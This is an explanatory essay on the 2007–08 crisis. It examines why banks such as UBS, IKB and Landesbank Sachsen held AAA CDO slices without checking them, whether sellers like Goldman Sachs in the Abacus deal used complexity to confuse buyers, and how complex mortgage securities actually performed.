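The Swiss bank UBS created CDOs and kept many of the super-senior slices because their returns were too low to attract outside buyers. It held about $50 billion of them when the crisis began. By mid-2008, UBS had written down $42.8 billion, including $21.7 billion on the super-senior slices, according to *Subprime Crisis* (2008), a review by the Swiss Federal Banking Commission that confirmed the bank's own account of its failures.

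UBS's risk staff measured these holdings, but they started from the rating. Their main tool was value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose over a short period. They gave the AAA rating so much weight that the super-senior slices seemed to add no risk and dropped out of key reports. Staff also ran stress tests based on past market shocks, but rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. Their systems held too little information about the mortgages, including the year lenders had made them.

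Hedging also hid UBS's exposure from its senior managers. Some hedges covered only the first 2 to 4 percent of losses, yet the reports those managers received left out the whole hedged position. On a $1 billion slice, such a hedge would absorb at most $40 million of losses, but the report would also omit the other $960 million. UBS eventually wrote down its super-senior slices by about 43 percent.

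Some people at UBS knew more than these reports showed. Its research department gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", although its analysts did not expect AAA securities to suffer. Internal auditors told a risk committee that losses could suddenly wipe out a CDO's lower slices. The committee asked for a detailed review of the investment bank's holdings, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

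### Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and AIG

On October 15, 2007, Citigroup told the public it had $13 billion of subprime exposure. The figure presented to its board was $55 billion, according to questions that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) sent the bank. The larger figure included $16 billion of super-senior debt and $27 billion of "puts", which obliged Citigroup to buy securities if other investors no longer wanted them.

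Citigroup valued its super-senior slices from recent sales. Barnes testified that it also ran stress tests on whole divisions, trading desks and individual market factors. Charles Prince, the chief executive, told the Commission that $40 billion of AAA paper on a $2 trillion balance sheet "would not in any way have excited my attention", according to HousingWire.

Citigroup did pay for advice on whether to expand. According to City A.M.'s *Citi tells how it lost $50bn*, Thomas Maheras, a former co-head of its capital markets business, testified that the bank increased its mortgage holdings after a consulting firm's study. The headline's $50 billion is close to the bank's entire exposure, so it may overstate the loss.

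AIG used a model designed by Gary Gorton to assess the super-senior slices it insured. After studying the market, the company began to cut back on insuring subprime CDOs in 2006, but it still owed payments on the swaps it had already sold. Securities firms then kept more of the risk from their own deals, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission names Citigroup and Merrill Lynch among the leading promoters. Gorton told the Commission that this seemed odd, given what AIG had concluded.

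Toward the end of the boom, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, the CDO business worked only because banks such as UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup were willing to keep the super-senior slices, which let them go on earning fees for creating CDOs. Even an underwriter that had earned $12.5 million on a $1 billion deal would lose as much as it had earned if a $620 million super-senior slice it kept lost about 2 percent of its value.

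### IKB and Landesbank Sachsen

IKB, a German bank that lent mainly to medium-sized companies, began buying large amounts of structured securities in 2001. IKB's *Restated Financial Statements and Management Report 2006/2007* lists €6.8 billion of these securities on the bank's own books in March 2007. Rhineland Funding, a separate program that IKB advised, held another €12.7 billion, 99.8 percent of it rated investment grade (BBB-minus or better). Rhineland paid for these long-term securities by selling commercial paper that came due within months. IKB had promised to lend Rhineland €8.1 billion if the paper stopped selling.

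The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers later investigated how IKB had judged these risks. IKB's press release on the findings, *PricewaterhouseCoopers-Bericht liegt vor* (2007), describes weak risk analysis and large subprime purchases made without adequate control. The supervisory board learned about the subprime risks only at the end of July 2007, when the bank was already being rescued. KfW, a state-owned bank and IKB's largest shareholder, took over the €8.1 billion promise. A later estimate was that the rescue could cost KfW €4.8 billion (*KfW exposure to IKB losses rises to €4.8 billion*), about 18 times the operating profit IKB first reported for its last year before the crisis.

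IKB had also agreed, through a vehicle called Havenrock, to bear some of the risk on loans that other banks had promised Rhineland. In *German banks take on $520 million in IKB losses*, IKB calls this risk "almost undetectable" because it was on page 92 of a 400-page prospectus. A reader spending two minutes a page would have reached it in about three hours.

Landesbank Sachsen, a bank owned mainly by the state of Saxony and its municipalities, took similar risks on a larger scale. The Sächsischer Rechnungshof's *Landesbank Sachsen Girozentrale* (2009), a report by Saxony's state auditors, puts the bank's capital market business at €41 billion in mid-2007. Its core capital was only €1.4 billion. The bank relied on outside ratings to judge the risk of default and spread its purchases across industries and countries. As far as the auditors could tell, this was adequate. They blamed the bank's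 collapse on the size of the business and its dependence on short-term funding.

The bank's Dublin subsidiary had promised to cover losses if Ormond Quay, a program holding €17.3 billion in securities, had to sell them below a set price. The program's rules called for a sale if prices fell to 97 percent of what it had paid. A sale at that price would have lost €519 million, more than a third of the bank's core capital. Medienservice Sachsen's *Zusammenfassung des Ernst & Young-Berichts*, a summary of an investigation for Saxony's finance ministry, reports that the promise never appeared in the bank's quarterly risk reports.

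From 2002 to 2006, the bank's capital market business earned €317 million, including €104 million in 2006. The auditors calculated that a rise of half a percentage point in funding costs would have cost €150 million a year. When the funding disappeared in August 2007, Saxony had to find a buyer. The sale brought in €328 million, €364 million less than the owners had invested. Saxony also guaranteed up to €2.75 billion of further losses. The Irish Times' *Blame for German bank collapse lies a lot closer to home* later put the cost to its taxpayers at €429 million and still rising.

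After an inspection in 2004 and 2005, the German regulator BaFin warned the bank's managers about the funding risk, pointing out that the business could work only if markets were never disrupted. The bank kept expanding, and Ormond Quay was still buying between May and July 2007.

### Capital rules written in ratings

Banks needed only a fifth as much capital for AAA securities as for BBB ones, so they had a reason to want an AAA rating whether or not they believed it. Suppose a bank must hold $1.60 of capital for every $100 of AAA securities and $8 for every $100 of BBB securities. If it buys $100 million of an AAA tranche at a margin of 0.40 percent, it earns $400,000 a year on $1.6 million of capital, a return of 25 percent. A cautious bank that held $8 million, as it would for a BBB tranche, would earn 5 percent. A bank that did its own research wouldn't increase its return by confirming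 the rating, and it would lose a purchase that looked very profitable if the research contradicted the rating.

American regulators lowered the capital charge for AAA tranches in the 2001 Recourse Rule, which used an early version of the international Basel II standard. Miller (2023), in *Regulation, CDO Exposures, and Debt Guarantees through the Financial Crisis*, looked for dates when the pace of CDO creation changed. Issuance by large American commercial banks first changed pace around the rule's release. Investment banks, which were not subject to the rule, showed no such change then, but did around 2004, when the Securities and Exchange Commission applied similar charges to them.

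This pattern suggests that the rule increased the supply of CDOs, but other things changed at about the same time, including the industry's turn to housing. Miller also estimates the cost of making banks solvent again during the crisis. At the peak, it was about $65 billion higher on average for banks that had sent regulators comments on the proposed rule. Those banks were large and had more to lose, so their size may explain part of the difference.

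Capital charges could be even lower for securities that a bank held for trading. According to Hardie and MacKenzie, Norah Barger of the Federal Reserve believed that banks bought many of the safest, lowest-paying CDO tranches only because of these lower charges. Insurers and pension funds had their own regulatory reasons to prefer highly rated securities.

Some institutions also wrote ratings into their own policies. In 2001 Landesbank Sachsen adopted a strategy that limited its lending to borrowers with an outside rating. One member of its management board objected and correctly predicted that margins would shrink from 2005. A policy like this is easy to enforce because staff can show they followed it without forming an opinion of the loans.

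### Cheap funding and early bonuses

Until the summer of 2007, UBS lent money to all its businesses on the same favorable terms, whatever they used it for. A trading desk that borrowed $1 billion at the benchmark rate and held a super-senior slice paying 0.10 percent more would report a profit of $1 million a year. If the bank charged the desk an extra 0.20 percent for tying up the money for years, the same slice would lose $1 million a year. Because UBS did not add such a charge, a very small margin looked like profit, and the desk could earn more by holding more.

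Landesbank Sachsen could borrow cheaply because Saxony guaranteed its debts. The auditors concluded that its structured securities had become profitable only because of that guarantee. As margins shrank, the bank bought more of them to keep its profits up.

Bonuses can discourage traders from checking securities even when everyone is honest, because a trader who investigates a security and turns it down gives up income that would have counted toward that year's bonus. UBS recorded the income from super-senior slices immediately, while any losses would come later. The bank admitted in its report to shareholders that pay gave staff "insufficient incentives to protect the UBS franchise long-term", according to Lanka Business Online. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for bigger bonuses. The managers added to the super-senior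 holdings in the second quarter of 2007, which suggests that they believed the slices were safe.

### Which buyers could have checked?

The table shows how many CDOs each investor could have paid someone to read with its yearly income, at $404,000 per CDO and treating one euro as one dollar. UBS's income is a generous estimate that assumes a margin of 0.40 percent. The figures for Deutsche Bank and Bank of New York Mellon come from Hardie and MacKenzie and are earnings on commitments to support similar investments.

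| Investor | Amount | Yearly income | CDOs it could pay to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, super-senior slices | $50 billion | $200 million | 495 |
| Landesbank Sachsen, Dublin unit | €8.3 billion | €44.2 million | 109 |
| Deutsche Bank | €6.3 billion | €6 million | 15 |
| Bank of New York Mellon | $3.2 billion | $3 million | 7 |
| Buyer of one $10 million CDO tranche | $10 million | $40,000 | 0.1 |

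The buyer of a single small tranche had to rely on someone else's analysis or stay out of the market, but UBS and Landesbank Sachsen could afford their own. UBS had also created many of the CDOs it held, so it already had the documents and people who understood them. For these banks, weak incentives explain the lack of checking better than cost does.

### Was it reasonable to trust the AAA record?

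Saxony's finance ministry argued that the whole banking industry had considered AAA securities safe, even when banks paid for them with short-term debt. BaFin had not banned the business, and the ministry said it could not be expected to see risks that the experts had missed. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission likewise noted that supervisors and almost all other market participants had made the same mistakes as UBS.

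Suppose UBS had applied the ten-year default rate of AAA company bonds, 0.19 percent, to its $50 billion of super-senior slices and expected to lose 40 percent of any slice that defaulted. By the formula for the value of a check, knowing in advance which slices would fail would have been worth about $38 million. If each slice made up 62 percent of a $1 billion CDO, UBS held slices of about 80 CDOs, and reading all their documents would have cost about $33 million. Reading would not have identified every bad slice, so a bank that fully trusted the default record had little reason to read the documents. But if UBS had thought the chance of default was 1 percent, the same knowledge would have been worth $198 million, six times the cost of reading.

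The record came mainly from company bonds, so it gave no grounds for ruling out a risk of 1 percent. CDOs made mostly of mortgage securities had existed for only about five years, all good years for housing. Even with a 45 percent chance of a housing slump each year, there would be a one-in-20 chance of seeing none in five years. The thousands of tranches add little to this record, since one slump would hit them all.

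Older structured securities had a worse record. Miller describes heavy losses on highly rated notes backed by Mexican government debt when the peso collapsed in the mid-1990s, and similar failures in Asia and Russia a few years later. Landesbank Sachsen tested its holdings against the Russian crisis and the September 2001 attacks and found nothing alarming. The auditors thought the collapse of Japan's property bubble would have been a more relevant test.

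They also pointed out that not every bank had gone into this business on a large scale. A good record might justify buying some AAA securities without checking them, but not holding €41 billion of investments on €1.4 billion of capital, which a 3.5 percent fall in the investments' value would use up.

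## Did sellers make the securities complex on purpose?

A CDO's design made it expensive to check, and the bank selling it chose the design. If confusing buyers was profitable, sellers had a motive to make their securities more complicated than necessary. Economists call adding complexity to confuse buyers "obfuscation". There is good evidence that some sellers of mortgage securities withheld facts from buyers, but little evidence that they added complexity to confuse them.

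### How confusion can pay

Hiding information should normally backfire. Sensible travelers who notice that a hotel hides its parking fee will assume it is high, so hotels with low fees have a reason to advertise them. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains how hiding fees can still work when some customers never think about the extras.

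In their example, it costs Hilton $100 to supply a room. Guests who haven't thought about extras spend another $20 on things like parking and room service, which for simplicity cost Hilton nothing. Competition pushes Hilton's profit to zero, so it advertises the room at $80. A rival called Transparent charges $100 with free extras and warns travelers about Hilton's. Travelers who hear the warning still choose Hilton, because they now know to avoid the extras. If avoiding them costs $10 in money and trouble, a stay at Hilton costs $90 in total, compared with $100 at Transparent or at Hilton with the extras.

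Competition therefore doesn't remove the hidden charges as long as enough guests are unaware of them, even when advertising is free. If half the guests avoid the extras, Hilton collects an average of only $10 per guest from the extras and must charge $90 for the room. An informed guest then pays $100 in total, the same as at Transparent. If more than half avoid the extras, Transparent becomes the better deal for informed guests.

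Other models also predict that competition may not help buyers. In *Strategic price complexity in retail financial markets* (Carlin, 2009), firms complicate their prices so that some customers never learn which firm is cheapest, and prices may rise as more firms enter. In Ellison and Wolitzky's *A search cost model of obfuscation* (2012), buyers are rational but need time to learn each price, and firms can secretly lengthen that time. If comparing prices becomes easier, firms obfuscate more and partly undo the improvement. *Price complexity and buyer confusion in markets* tested Carlin's model in a laboratory. When a computer played the buyers, expensive sellers chose complicated prices more often than cheaper sellers did, but the evidence for this pattern was weaker with human buyers.

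These models don't fit mortgage securities very well. Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2016) point out in *Complexity in Structured Finance* that the models are about hidden prices, whereas buyers of mortgage securities could easily see the price but had trouble judging the quality. Asriyan and colleagues (2023) model hidden quality instead in *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex*. In their model, products become more complex and better when the designer's interests move closer to the buyer's, but more complex and worse when demand rises or competition between designers falls.

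CDO buyers were also professionals, so one might have expected them to assume the worst about anything they couldn't examine, but an AAA rating gave them a reason not to. A seller could therefore benefit from complexity without fooling buyers directly, if the rating was too generous.

### Complex investments for European households

The clearest evidence that sellers earn more from complex products comes from retail structured products, which banks sell to households. The investor's return follows a formula, often based on a stock index. Fixeo, sold by the French bank Crédit Agricole in 2010, lasted up to three years. If the index was at or above its starting level after 18 months, investors received 112 percent of their money and the product ended. If not, the product ran for the full three years, and investors received 124 percent if the index had recovered by then. If the index was still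 down by 40 percent or less, they got their money back. If it had fallen further, they bore the whole loss. Fixeo's headline rate, the yearly return in the best case, was 8 percent.

*Catering to investors through product complexity* (Célérier and Vallée, 2016) analyzed descriptions of 53,541 of these products, sold in 16 countries from 2002 to 2010 for a total of about €1.45 trillion. A computer program counted the features in each formula, the scenarios that could change the payout, and the characters in the description. Fixeo had three features and four scenarios, while the average product had 2.5 features. Complexity rose by more than 15 percent over the period.

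Each extra feature was associated with a headline rate 0.29 percentage points higher, after allowing for differences such as the bank, the country and the length of the investment. Célérier and Vallée estimated what banks earned by comparing the prices of 141 products with the cost of hedging them. The difference, which banks did not disclose, averaged 0.76 percent of the investment per year and was 0.34 points higher for each extra feature. Among 5,282 products that had matured, investors' yearly return was 0.40 points lower for each extra feature.

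The hedging cost also doesn't include what banks pay to design a product. But on a five-year product of €21 million, the average size in the data, an extra 0.34 points a year comes to about €357,000. That seems far more than it would cost to add one feature to a formula.

Even so, banks may have added complexity only because they wanted to offer high headline rates. When interest rates fell by one percentage point, the gap between headline rates and ordinary interest rates widened by 0.64 points, and products became riskier and more complex. A bank that wants to advertise 8 percent when safe investments pay 3 has to attach conditions that make the 8 percent unlikely or expose the investor to losses. In a 2016 version of their paper, Célérier and Vallée described banks as using complexity strategically, but the published version, *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (2017), calls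 it a by-product of catering to investors who want high returns.

The products may also have helped some households. Calvet, Célérier and colleagues found that introducing the products led more people to invest in the stock market, with a larger effect among relatively poor households.

### What Goldman Sachs told buyers of Abacus

Abacus 2007-AC1 was a synthetic CDO based on 90 subprime RMBS slices rated BBB. In April 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Goldman Sachs and its employee Fabrice Tourre over how they had sold it. According to the complaint, the hedge fund Paulson & Co. wanted to bet against subprime mortgages and asked Goldman to find investors for the other side. Paulson looked for bonds it expected to fail, favoring pools with many adjustable-rate loans, borrowers with low credit scores, and homes in states such as Florida and Nevada, where prices had risen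 quickly.

Goldman brought in ACA Management, an experienced CDO manager, to select the portfolio, and sent it Paulson's list of 123 bonds in January 2007. ACA kept 55 of them and suggested 31 others. Paulson struck out eight of ACA's recommendations during further negotiation, and they agreed on a final 90. An ACA employee asked whether Paulson had explained why it removed all the deals from Wells Fargo, which had a reputation as one of the better subprime lenders. The SEC alleged that Goldman had misled ACA into thinking Paulson would buy the bottom slice and so have a reason to want good bonds.

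Buyers received a 9-page term sheet, a 65-page presentation and a 178-page offering memorandum. All three named ACA as the party that selected the portfolio, and none mentioned Paulson. The German bank IKB had told Goldman it no longer felt comfortable buying CDOs without an independent manager. IKB bought $150 million of AAA notes, which paid about $1.5 million a year above LIBOR, and lost almost everything within months. ACA's parent company insured the $909 million super-senior slice. Investors lost more than $1 billion in total. Paulson gained about as much, and paid Goldman about $15 million for arranging the deal.

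Goldman Sachs (2010) replied that ACA had independently approved the portfolio, that the documents listed every bond, and that Goldman itself had lost more than $90 million. It attributed investors' losses to the collapse of the whole sector, not to the choice of bonds. Paulson & Co. also stated that ACA had sole authority over the selection. According to the SEC's complaint, ACA had already bought 62 of the 123 bonds on Paulson's list for itself or its other deals, which supports this defense. But none of this explains why Goldman left Paulson out of the documents.

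In July 2010 Goldman agreed to pay $550 million ($250 million to investors and $300 million to the US Treasury) and to change how it reviewed marketing materials for mortgage securities. According to the SEC's settlement notice, *Goldman, Sachs & Co. and Fabrice Tourre* (2010), Goldman neither admitted nor denied the charges, but acknowledged that it was a mistake to name ACA as the selector without disclosing Paulson's role and opposing interests. The case against Tourre continued.

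Abacus is strong evidence that a seller withheld an important fact, but weak evidence that it used complexity to do so. At two minutes a page, IKB could have read the offering memorandum in about six hours and still not have learned about Paulson, though one more sentence in it would have disclosed his involvement. IKB could also have afforded the separate task of studying the bonds. Reading 90 prospectuses of 200 pages each would take 600 hours and, at $400 an hour, cost $240,000, or about two months of its margin on the notes.

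The messages quoted in the complaint don't show a plan to confuse buyers either. An internal Goldman memo described the ability to carry out complicated deals for clients as key to the business. A Paulson employee wrote that ordinary investors had "neither the analytical tools nor the institutional framework" to act before losses arrived, so at least one party knew that buyers were at a disadvantage. But Tourre told a friend that he had created complex trades "without necessarily understanding all of the implications," so he is unlikely to have carefully designed them to be misunderstood.

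### Reasons that don't involve confusing anyone

Making safe bonds out of risky loans takes more structure than making them out of good loans. Suppose a designer wants the AAA tranche to survive the worst losses that seem possible. If a pool of good loans could lose 3 percent, the designer can sell $97 of every $100 as AAA and keep the other $3. With subprime loans that could lose 23 percent, the designer must find buyers for $23 of riskier claims. Those buyers want different levels of risk, so the deal needs more tranches and more rules for dividing the money. Some RMBS also split their loans into groups, and cash from a healthy group could support the senior tranches of a failing one. This further protected investors, but they had to understand both groups.

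Ghent and colleagues note that complex securities had long been a way to sell risky debt. The modern market for commercial mortgage securities grew out of the need to sell the assets of failed savings and loan associations, and the first CDOs held risky debt from companies and emerging-market governments.

Investors also wanted more AAA debt than companies could supply, partly because bank capital rules favored it. Some economists attribute the demand partly to a worldwide surplus of savings, much of it Chinese, whose holders wanted dollar investments. Strong demand explains why banks kept finding new ways to produce AAA tranches, but it didn't guarantee that the tranches were good. In the model by Asriyan and colleagues, higher demand itself leads to more complex and worse products.

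Much of the remaining complexity came from solving practical problems one at a time. *Through a Glass Darkly* (Tischer and Leaver, 2017) studies the offering documents of 373 CDOs issued from 2001 to 2008 and describes their design as "bricolage", or improvising with whatever is available. A typical deal used one shell company in Delaware to avoid a tax charge, another in the Cayman Islands to reduce regulatory costs, and a listing on the Irish Stock Exchange to reduce tax on interest. Lawyers were central to these arrangements, and the same leading law firms and banks often worked together.

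Banks had likewise used CDOs to get rid of unsold BBB slices, and swaps when those slices ran short. Each step made the securities harder to analyze, but the banks had a reason for it unrelated to confusing buyers.

Tischer and Leaver write that banks used independent managers partly to calm clients' fears of a conflict of interest. The number of management firms in their data rose from 5 in 2001 to 88 in 2007, but these managers could choose only from assets that a small group of firms had created. Tischer and Leaver suggest that the managers' presence may have made clients less cautious than they would have been if they had bought directly from the banks. ACA's name had a similar effect on IKB.

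### How to tell design from by-product

The two explanations predict different things, at least in their simplest forms.

| Evidence | Complexity meant to confuse buyers | Complexity as a by-product |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults on AAA tranches | More common in complex deals, with no extra interest to make up for it | No more common in complex deals |
| Sellers' profits | Higher on a complex product than on a simple one with the same headline rate and risk | The same on both, apart from design costs |
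| Sellers' internal documents | Reject simpler designs because buyers would understand them | Discuss taxes, ratings and unsold slices |
| Sellers' own investments | Avoid the tranches that are hardest to judge | Include some of them |

Ghent and colleagues found the default pattern in the middle column for RMBS. That is evidence against the idea that complexity merely turned bad loans into sound bonds, but it doesn't establish intent. Designers and rating agencies could have honestly overestimated how much protection complex structures gave.

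Célérier and Vallée's results on profits come closer to showing a motive, but they mainly looked at complexity, headline rates and risk one at a time. Complex products may have been more profitable because they offered higher headline rates or carried more risk. In 2010 France's market regulator limited formulas to three features for products on which investors could lose their capital. If banks had been profiting from confusion, their markups on those products should have fallen, but Célérier and Vallée's data end that year, too early to show whether they did.

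For CDOs, the Abacus documents show a hidden conflict of interest, but they don't show that anyone rejected a simpler design because buyers would have understood it. The best evidence against deliberate confusion is that banks held these securities themselves. UBS kept $50 billion of super-senior slices. It had trouble selling them because their returns were low, but a bank that had used complexity to disguise bad securities would hardly have kept so many.

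## Did complex securities do worse, and were buyers paid for the risk?

AAA tranches from complex RMBS deals defaulted more often than those from simpler deals, although they paid investors no extra interest. But AAA RMBS as a group lost only about 2 percent of their value by 2013. The heaviest AAA losses were in CDOs. Their AAA tranches paid an average margin of less than half a percent a year and lost more than half their value.

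### Complexity and defaults

Ghent and colleagues gathered data on 2,050 RMBS deals from 1999 to 2007. The loans were mostly subprime or Alt-A, a middle category that included many borrowers who hadn't fully documented their income. To measure complexity, they counted the tranches and loan groups in each deal and the pages in its prospectus supplement, the document that describes the deal. They also counted how many of those pages covered the loans and how many covered the rules for dividing the cash. They combined the five counts into an index, with weights between 11 and 25 percent. The average deal had 16 tranches, two loan groups and a 147-page supplement. The deal with the highest score had 68 tranches, ten loan groups and a 391-page supplement.

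Their definition of default is broad. A tranche counts as defaulted if it had lost any principal by August 2013, or if a rating agency had downgraded it to around CCC, well into the range for risky debt. By this definition, the default rate was 37 percent for AAA tranches, 80 percent for AA tranches and about 95 percent for those rated A or BBB.

AAA tranches that were one standard deviation more complex were 6.2 percentage points more likely to default, a 17 percent increase over the average default rate of 37 percent. In the version Ghent and colleagues published in 2019, the relative increase is 18 percent, and securities from complex deals also earned investors lower returns. For lower-rated tranches, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, but nearly all of them defaulted anyway.

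These estimates compare tranches with the same rating from the same year. Using the same year matters because deals grew more complex, from an average of 11 tranches in 1999 to 19 in 2006, while lending standards fell. Ghent and colleagues also adjusted for deal size, the protection below each tranche, the states where the borrowers lived, the yield, and disagreements between rating agencies. The pattern held among deals from the same underwriter, so careless underwriters building more complex deals don't fully explain it.

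About half the tranches also had data on borrowers' credit scores, missing paperwork and the size of the loans relative to the houses' value. Adjusting for these reduced the estimated effect across all ratings from 2.7 points to 1.9, so visible differences in the loans may explain part of the pattern.

A buyer could have counted a deal's tranches and pages in a few minutes. But few RMBS had defaulted before the crisis, so buyers had little evidence that the counts predicted anything.

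### Weak loans or leaky protection?

In *Deal complexity, loan performance, and the pricing of commercial mortgage backed securities*, Furfine (2011) studied deals from 2001 to 2007 that held loans on properties such as offices and shops. Loans in the more complex deals were less likely to be performing in early 2010. This could be only because weak loans need more elaborate protection, but the difference remained after Furfine allowed for the loans' visible features, later changes in property prices, and the firms involved.

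Ghent and colleagues object that this doesn't show harm to investors, because investors own the bonds rather than the loans. If underwriters put risky loans into deals with stronger protection, the loans will do worse even when the bonds are equally safe.

To deal with this problem in their own data, Ghent and colleagues controlled for the foreclosure rate of the loans behind each tranche. Foreclosure rates were about half a percentage point higher for each standard deviation of complexity, compared with an average rate of 15 percent. But adjusting for foreclosures reduced the effect of complexity on AAA defaults only from 6.2 percentage points to 6.1. They conclude that the loans were not the main problem, and suggest that complex rules let cash leak to the junior tranches.

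The cash would come from the surplus interest that subprime borrowers pay. In the average deal, this surplus was 4.1 percent a year, or about $41 million in the first year of a $1 billion pool. It first covers losses and builds a reserve. If the reserve is full by a set date and few borrowers are behind, the owner of the bottom slice can start taking the surplus. When defaults come later, the money already taken can no longer protect the AAA tranches.

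The issuer usually owned the bottom slice, so it could gain from an early release of cash. Ghent and colleagues cite Carrington, a firm that collected the mortgage payments in deals whose bottom slice it owned. Carrington modified many overdue loans so that they counted as up to date, which released millions of dollars to its own slice.

This explanation rests mostly on ruling out the alternative, because Ghent and colleagues did not trace the cash through the deals. Their foreclosure rates also come from a single month, August 2013, and don't show how much each foreclosure cost. Complex deals may therefore have had worse loans than the adjustment accounts for.

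Buyers did not demand higher yields on more complex securities. An increase of one standard deviation in complexity was associated with a yield about 0.01 percentage points lower, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Furfine found that investors in commercial mortgage securities paid more for bonds from deals with many tranches.

Furfine attributes the extra tranches to investors' preferences. In a $1.3 billion deal from 2011, the underwriters planned a single $583.5 million class of five-year bonds, then split it into three, with average lives of 2.4, 4.8 and 7.1 years, because investors wanted different terms. The split did not change the protection that the bonds got from the classes below them. Extra tranches of this kind raise a complexity score without making the bonds riskier.

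Investors' demand for different kinds of loans is a less convincing explanation for the loan groups in subprime deals. If underwriters had created the groups to meet that demand, the groups within a deal should have differed a lot. But Ghent and colleagues found that a group's average credit score was typically only 7 points from its deal's average, compared with 21 points from the average for all groups in deals of the same year.

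### How much AAA investors lost

*Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) measured the dollars investors lost rather than the number of defaults, using payment records for nearly every RMBS deal without a government-backed guarantee. AAA tranches issued up to 2008 had lost an average of 2.3 percent of their original value by December 2013. Losses were 33 percent on AA tranches, 39 percent on A and 47 percent on BBB, but AAA tranches made up almost nine tenths of the market.

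The table shows these results alongside Cordell and colleagues' estimates for CDOs. The RMBS figures are shares of the dollars invested, while the CDO figures are averages across tranches and include losses that were still to come as of 2011. Ospina and Uhlig left about $1 trillion of AAA tranches unassigned to any of the three loan types.

| AAA tranches | Amount issued | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
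| Subprime RMBS | $980 billion | 0.4% |
| Prime RMBS (mostly very large loans to good borrowers) | $1,173 billion | 1.3% |
| Alt-A RMBS | $1,210 billion | 6.5% |
| CDOs, senior AAA | $398 billion | 55% |
| CDOs, junior AAA | $138 billion | 80% |

Subprime loans were the riskiest of the three types, yet their AAA tranches lost the least, 0.42 percent, probably because they had more protection below them. Even those issued from 2006 to 2008 lost about 0.7 percent, while Alt-A AAA tranches from the same years lost 9.5 percent. According to Cordell and colleagues, the average AAA tranche in a subprime deal was safe until the pool lost 23 percent, compared with 6 percent in a prime or Alt-A deal. The more elaborate structure of subprime deals therefore gave AAA investors much of the protection its designers had promised.

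Ospina and Uhlig say that AAA securities "did ok", meaning in comparison with popular accounts of the crisis. Moody's scale allowed an AAA security to lose about 0.0055 percent over ten years. The average AAA RMBS lost about 400 times that amount, closer to what the scale allowed for a BBB-minus security. Subprime AAA tranches lost less than the average, but still more than 70 times what the scale allowed for AAA.

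A poor AAA RMBS still did far better than a typical AAA CDO. Cordell and colleagues estimated total write-downs of $420 billion on the 727 CDOs, which had issued $641 billion. Investors had already taken 71 percent of those write-downs by March 2011, so the total depends only partly on forecasts. CDO tranches below AAA came to about $106 billion. Even if those tranches lost everything, the remaining write-downs would equal about 59 percent of the AAA investors' money.

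The $420 billion in CDO losses is also more than the $314 billion that Ospina and Uhlig found for RMBS of every rating. CDO losses could be larger because CDOs also held other kinds of assets, because credit default swaps let several CDOs take losses on the same bond, and because CDOs held tranches of each other, so one loss could appear at several levels. Adding the two totals would count many losses twice, and some of the CDO losses were gains for whoever had bought protection.

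Cordell and colleagues also found signs that more complex CDOs did worse than simpler ones. CDOs with more assets had larger write-downs, after allowing for asset type and year of issue. So did the ten deals that had no details available on individual assets. But the year of issue mattered much more. Write-downs on 2007 deals were 47 points higher than on otherwise similar deals from 1999 and 2000.

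CDOs from Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Bear Stearns and UBS did worst, and all four banks also lost heavily on CDOs. CDOs from Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank, which had bet against the mortgage market, did not do significantly worse than those from small dealers.

### Why 37 percent and 2.3 percent can both be right

More than a third of AAA tranches could default while AAA investors lost only 2.3 percent because a deal usually has several AAA tranches, and a tranche can default without losing much. Suppose a deal has $800 million of AAA debt in five tranches, and the smallest, worth $80 million, takes losses before the other four. If it loses $8 million, one in five AAA tranches has defaulted, but AAA investors as a group have lost 1 percent of their money.

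Ospina and Uhlig's data show the same contrast. Of the AAA securities, 28 percent had losses. If those securities held 28 percent of the AAA money, they lost about 8 percent on average. Only 16 percent of AA securities had losses, but AA investors lost 33 percent of their money, so the AA securities with losses must have been much larger than average.

The rest of the gap comes from differences in definitions and samples. Ghent and colleagues counted a tranche as defaulted once an agency downgraded it to around CCC, even if it had made every payment due so far. They also left out fixed-rate securities and covered only about half the subprime and Alt-A deals on Bloomberg, while Ospina and Uhlig included prime loans. Some of the tranches at CCC may have lost money after 2013. Ospina and Uhlig expected final losses to be only somewhat higher, because $341 billion of lower-rated bonds would still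 take losses before the AAA tranches did.

The 17 or 18 percent increase in defaults is a poor guide to how much money complexity cost investors, because a tranche that lost 1 percent counts the same as one that lost everything.

Ospina and Uhlig also tested whether borrower data could have improved the ratings. They used details such as credit scores to estimate each AAA security's chance of a loss. Forty percent of AAA securities had a higher estimated chance of any loss than the average AA security, but only 3 percent had a higher estimated chance of a loss above 10 percent.

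Borrower data would have been more useful for tranches rated AA, A or BBB, including the BBB tranches that CDO managers bought. Studying credit scores would have done little to help an AAA investor avoid a large loss. Even these results overstate what a buyer could have learned in advance, because Ospina and Uhlig used the actual losses to work out how much weight each detail deserved.

### What a 0.40 percent margin covers

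In Hardie and MacKenzie's example, the CDO's AAA tranche paid 0.40 percent a year more than the buyer's borrowing cost, close to the average of 0.44 percent that Cordell and colleagues found for floating-rate AAA tranches. Losses averaging 0.40 percent a year would use up the whole margin. That is equivalent to losing the entire investment once in 250 years, or half of it once in 125 years.

The average senior AAA tranche lost 55 percent, which equals 138 years of margin, and the average junior AAA tranche lost the equivalent of 200 years. RMBS buyers did much better. Ghent and colleagues found an average AAA margin of 0.26 percent, so the 0.42 percent loss on subprime AAA tranches equals less than two years of margin. The loss on Alt-A tranches equals 25 years.

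Ospina and Uhlig estimate that buyers who held AAA RMBS to the end earned a modest 2.4 to 3.3 percent a year overall, depending on what the remaining debt was worth at the end of 2013. Ten-year US government bonds yielded between 3 and 4 percent in 2008. Most subprime tranches had floating rates, so their income fell as interest rates dropped, although a buyer who had borrowed at a floating rate would also have paid less interest.

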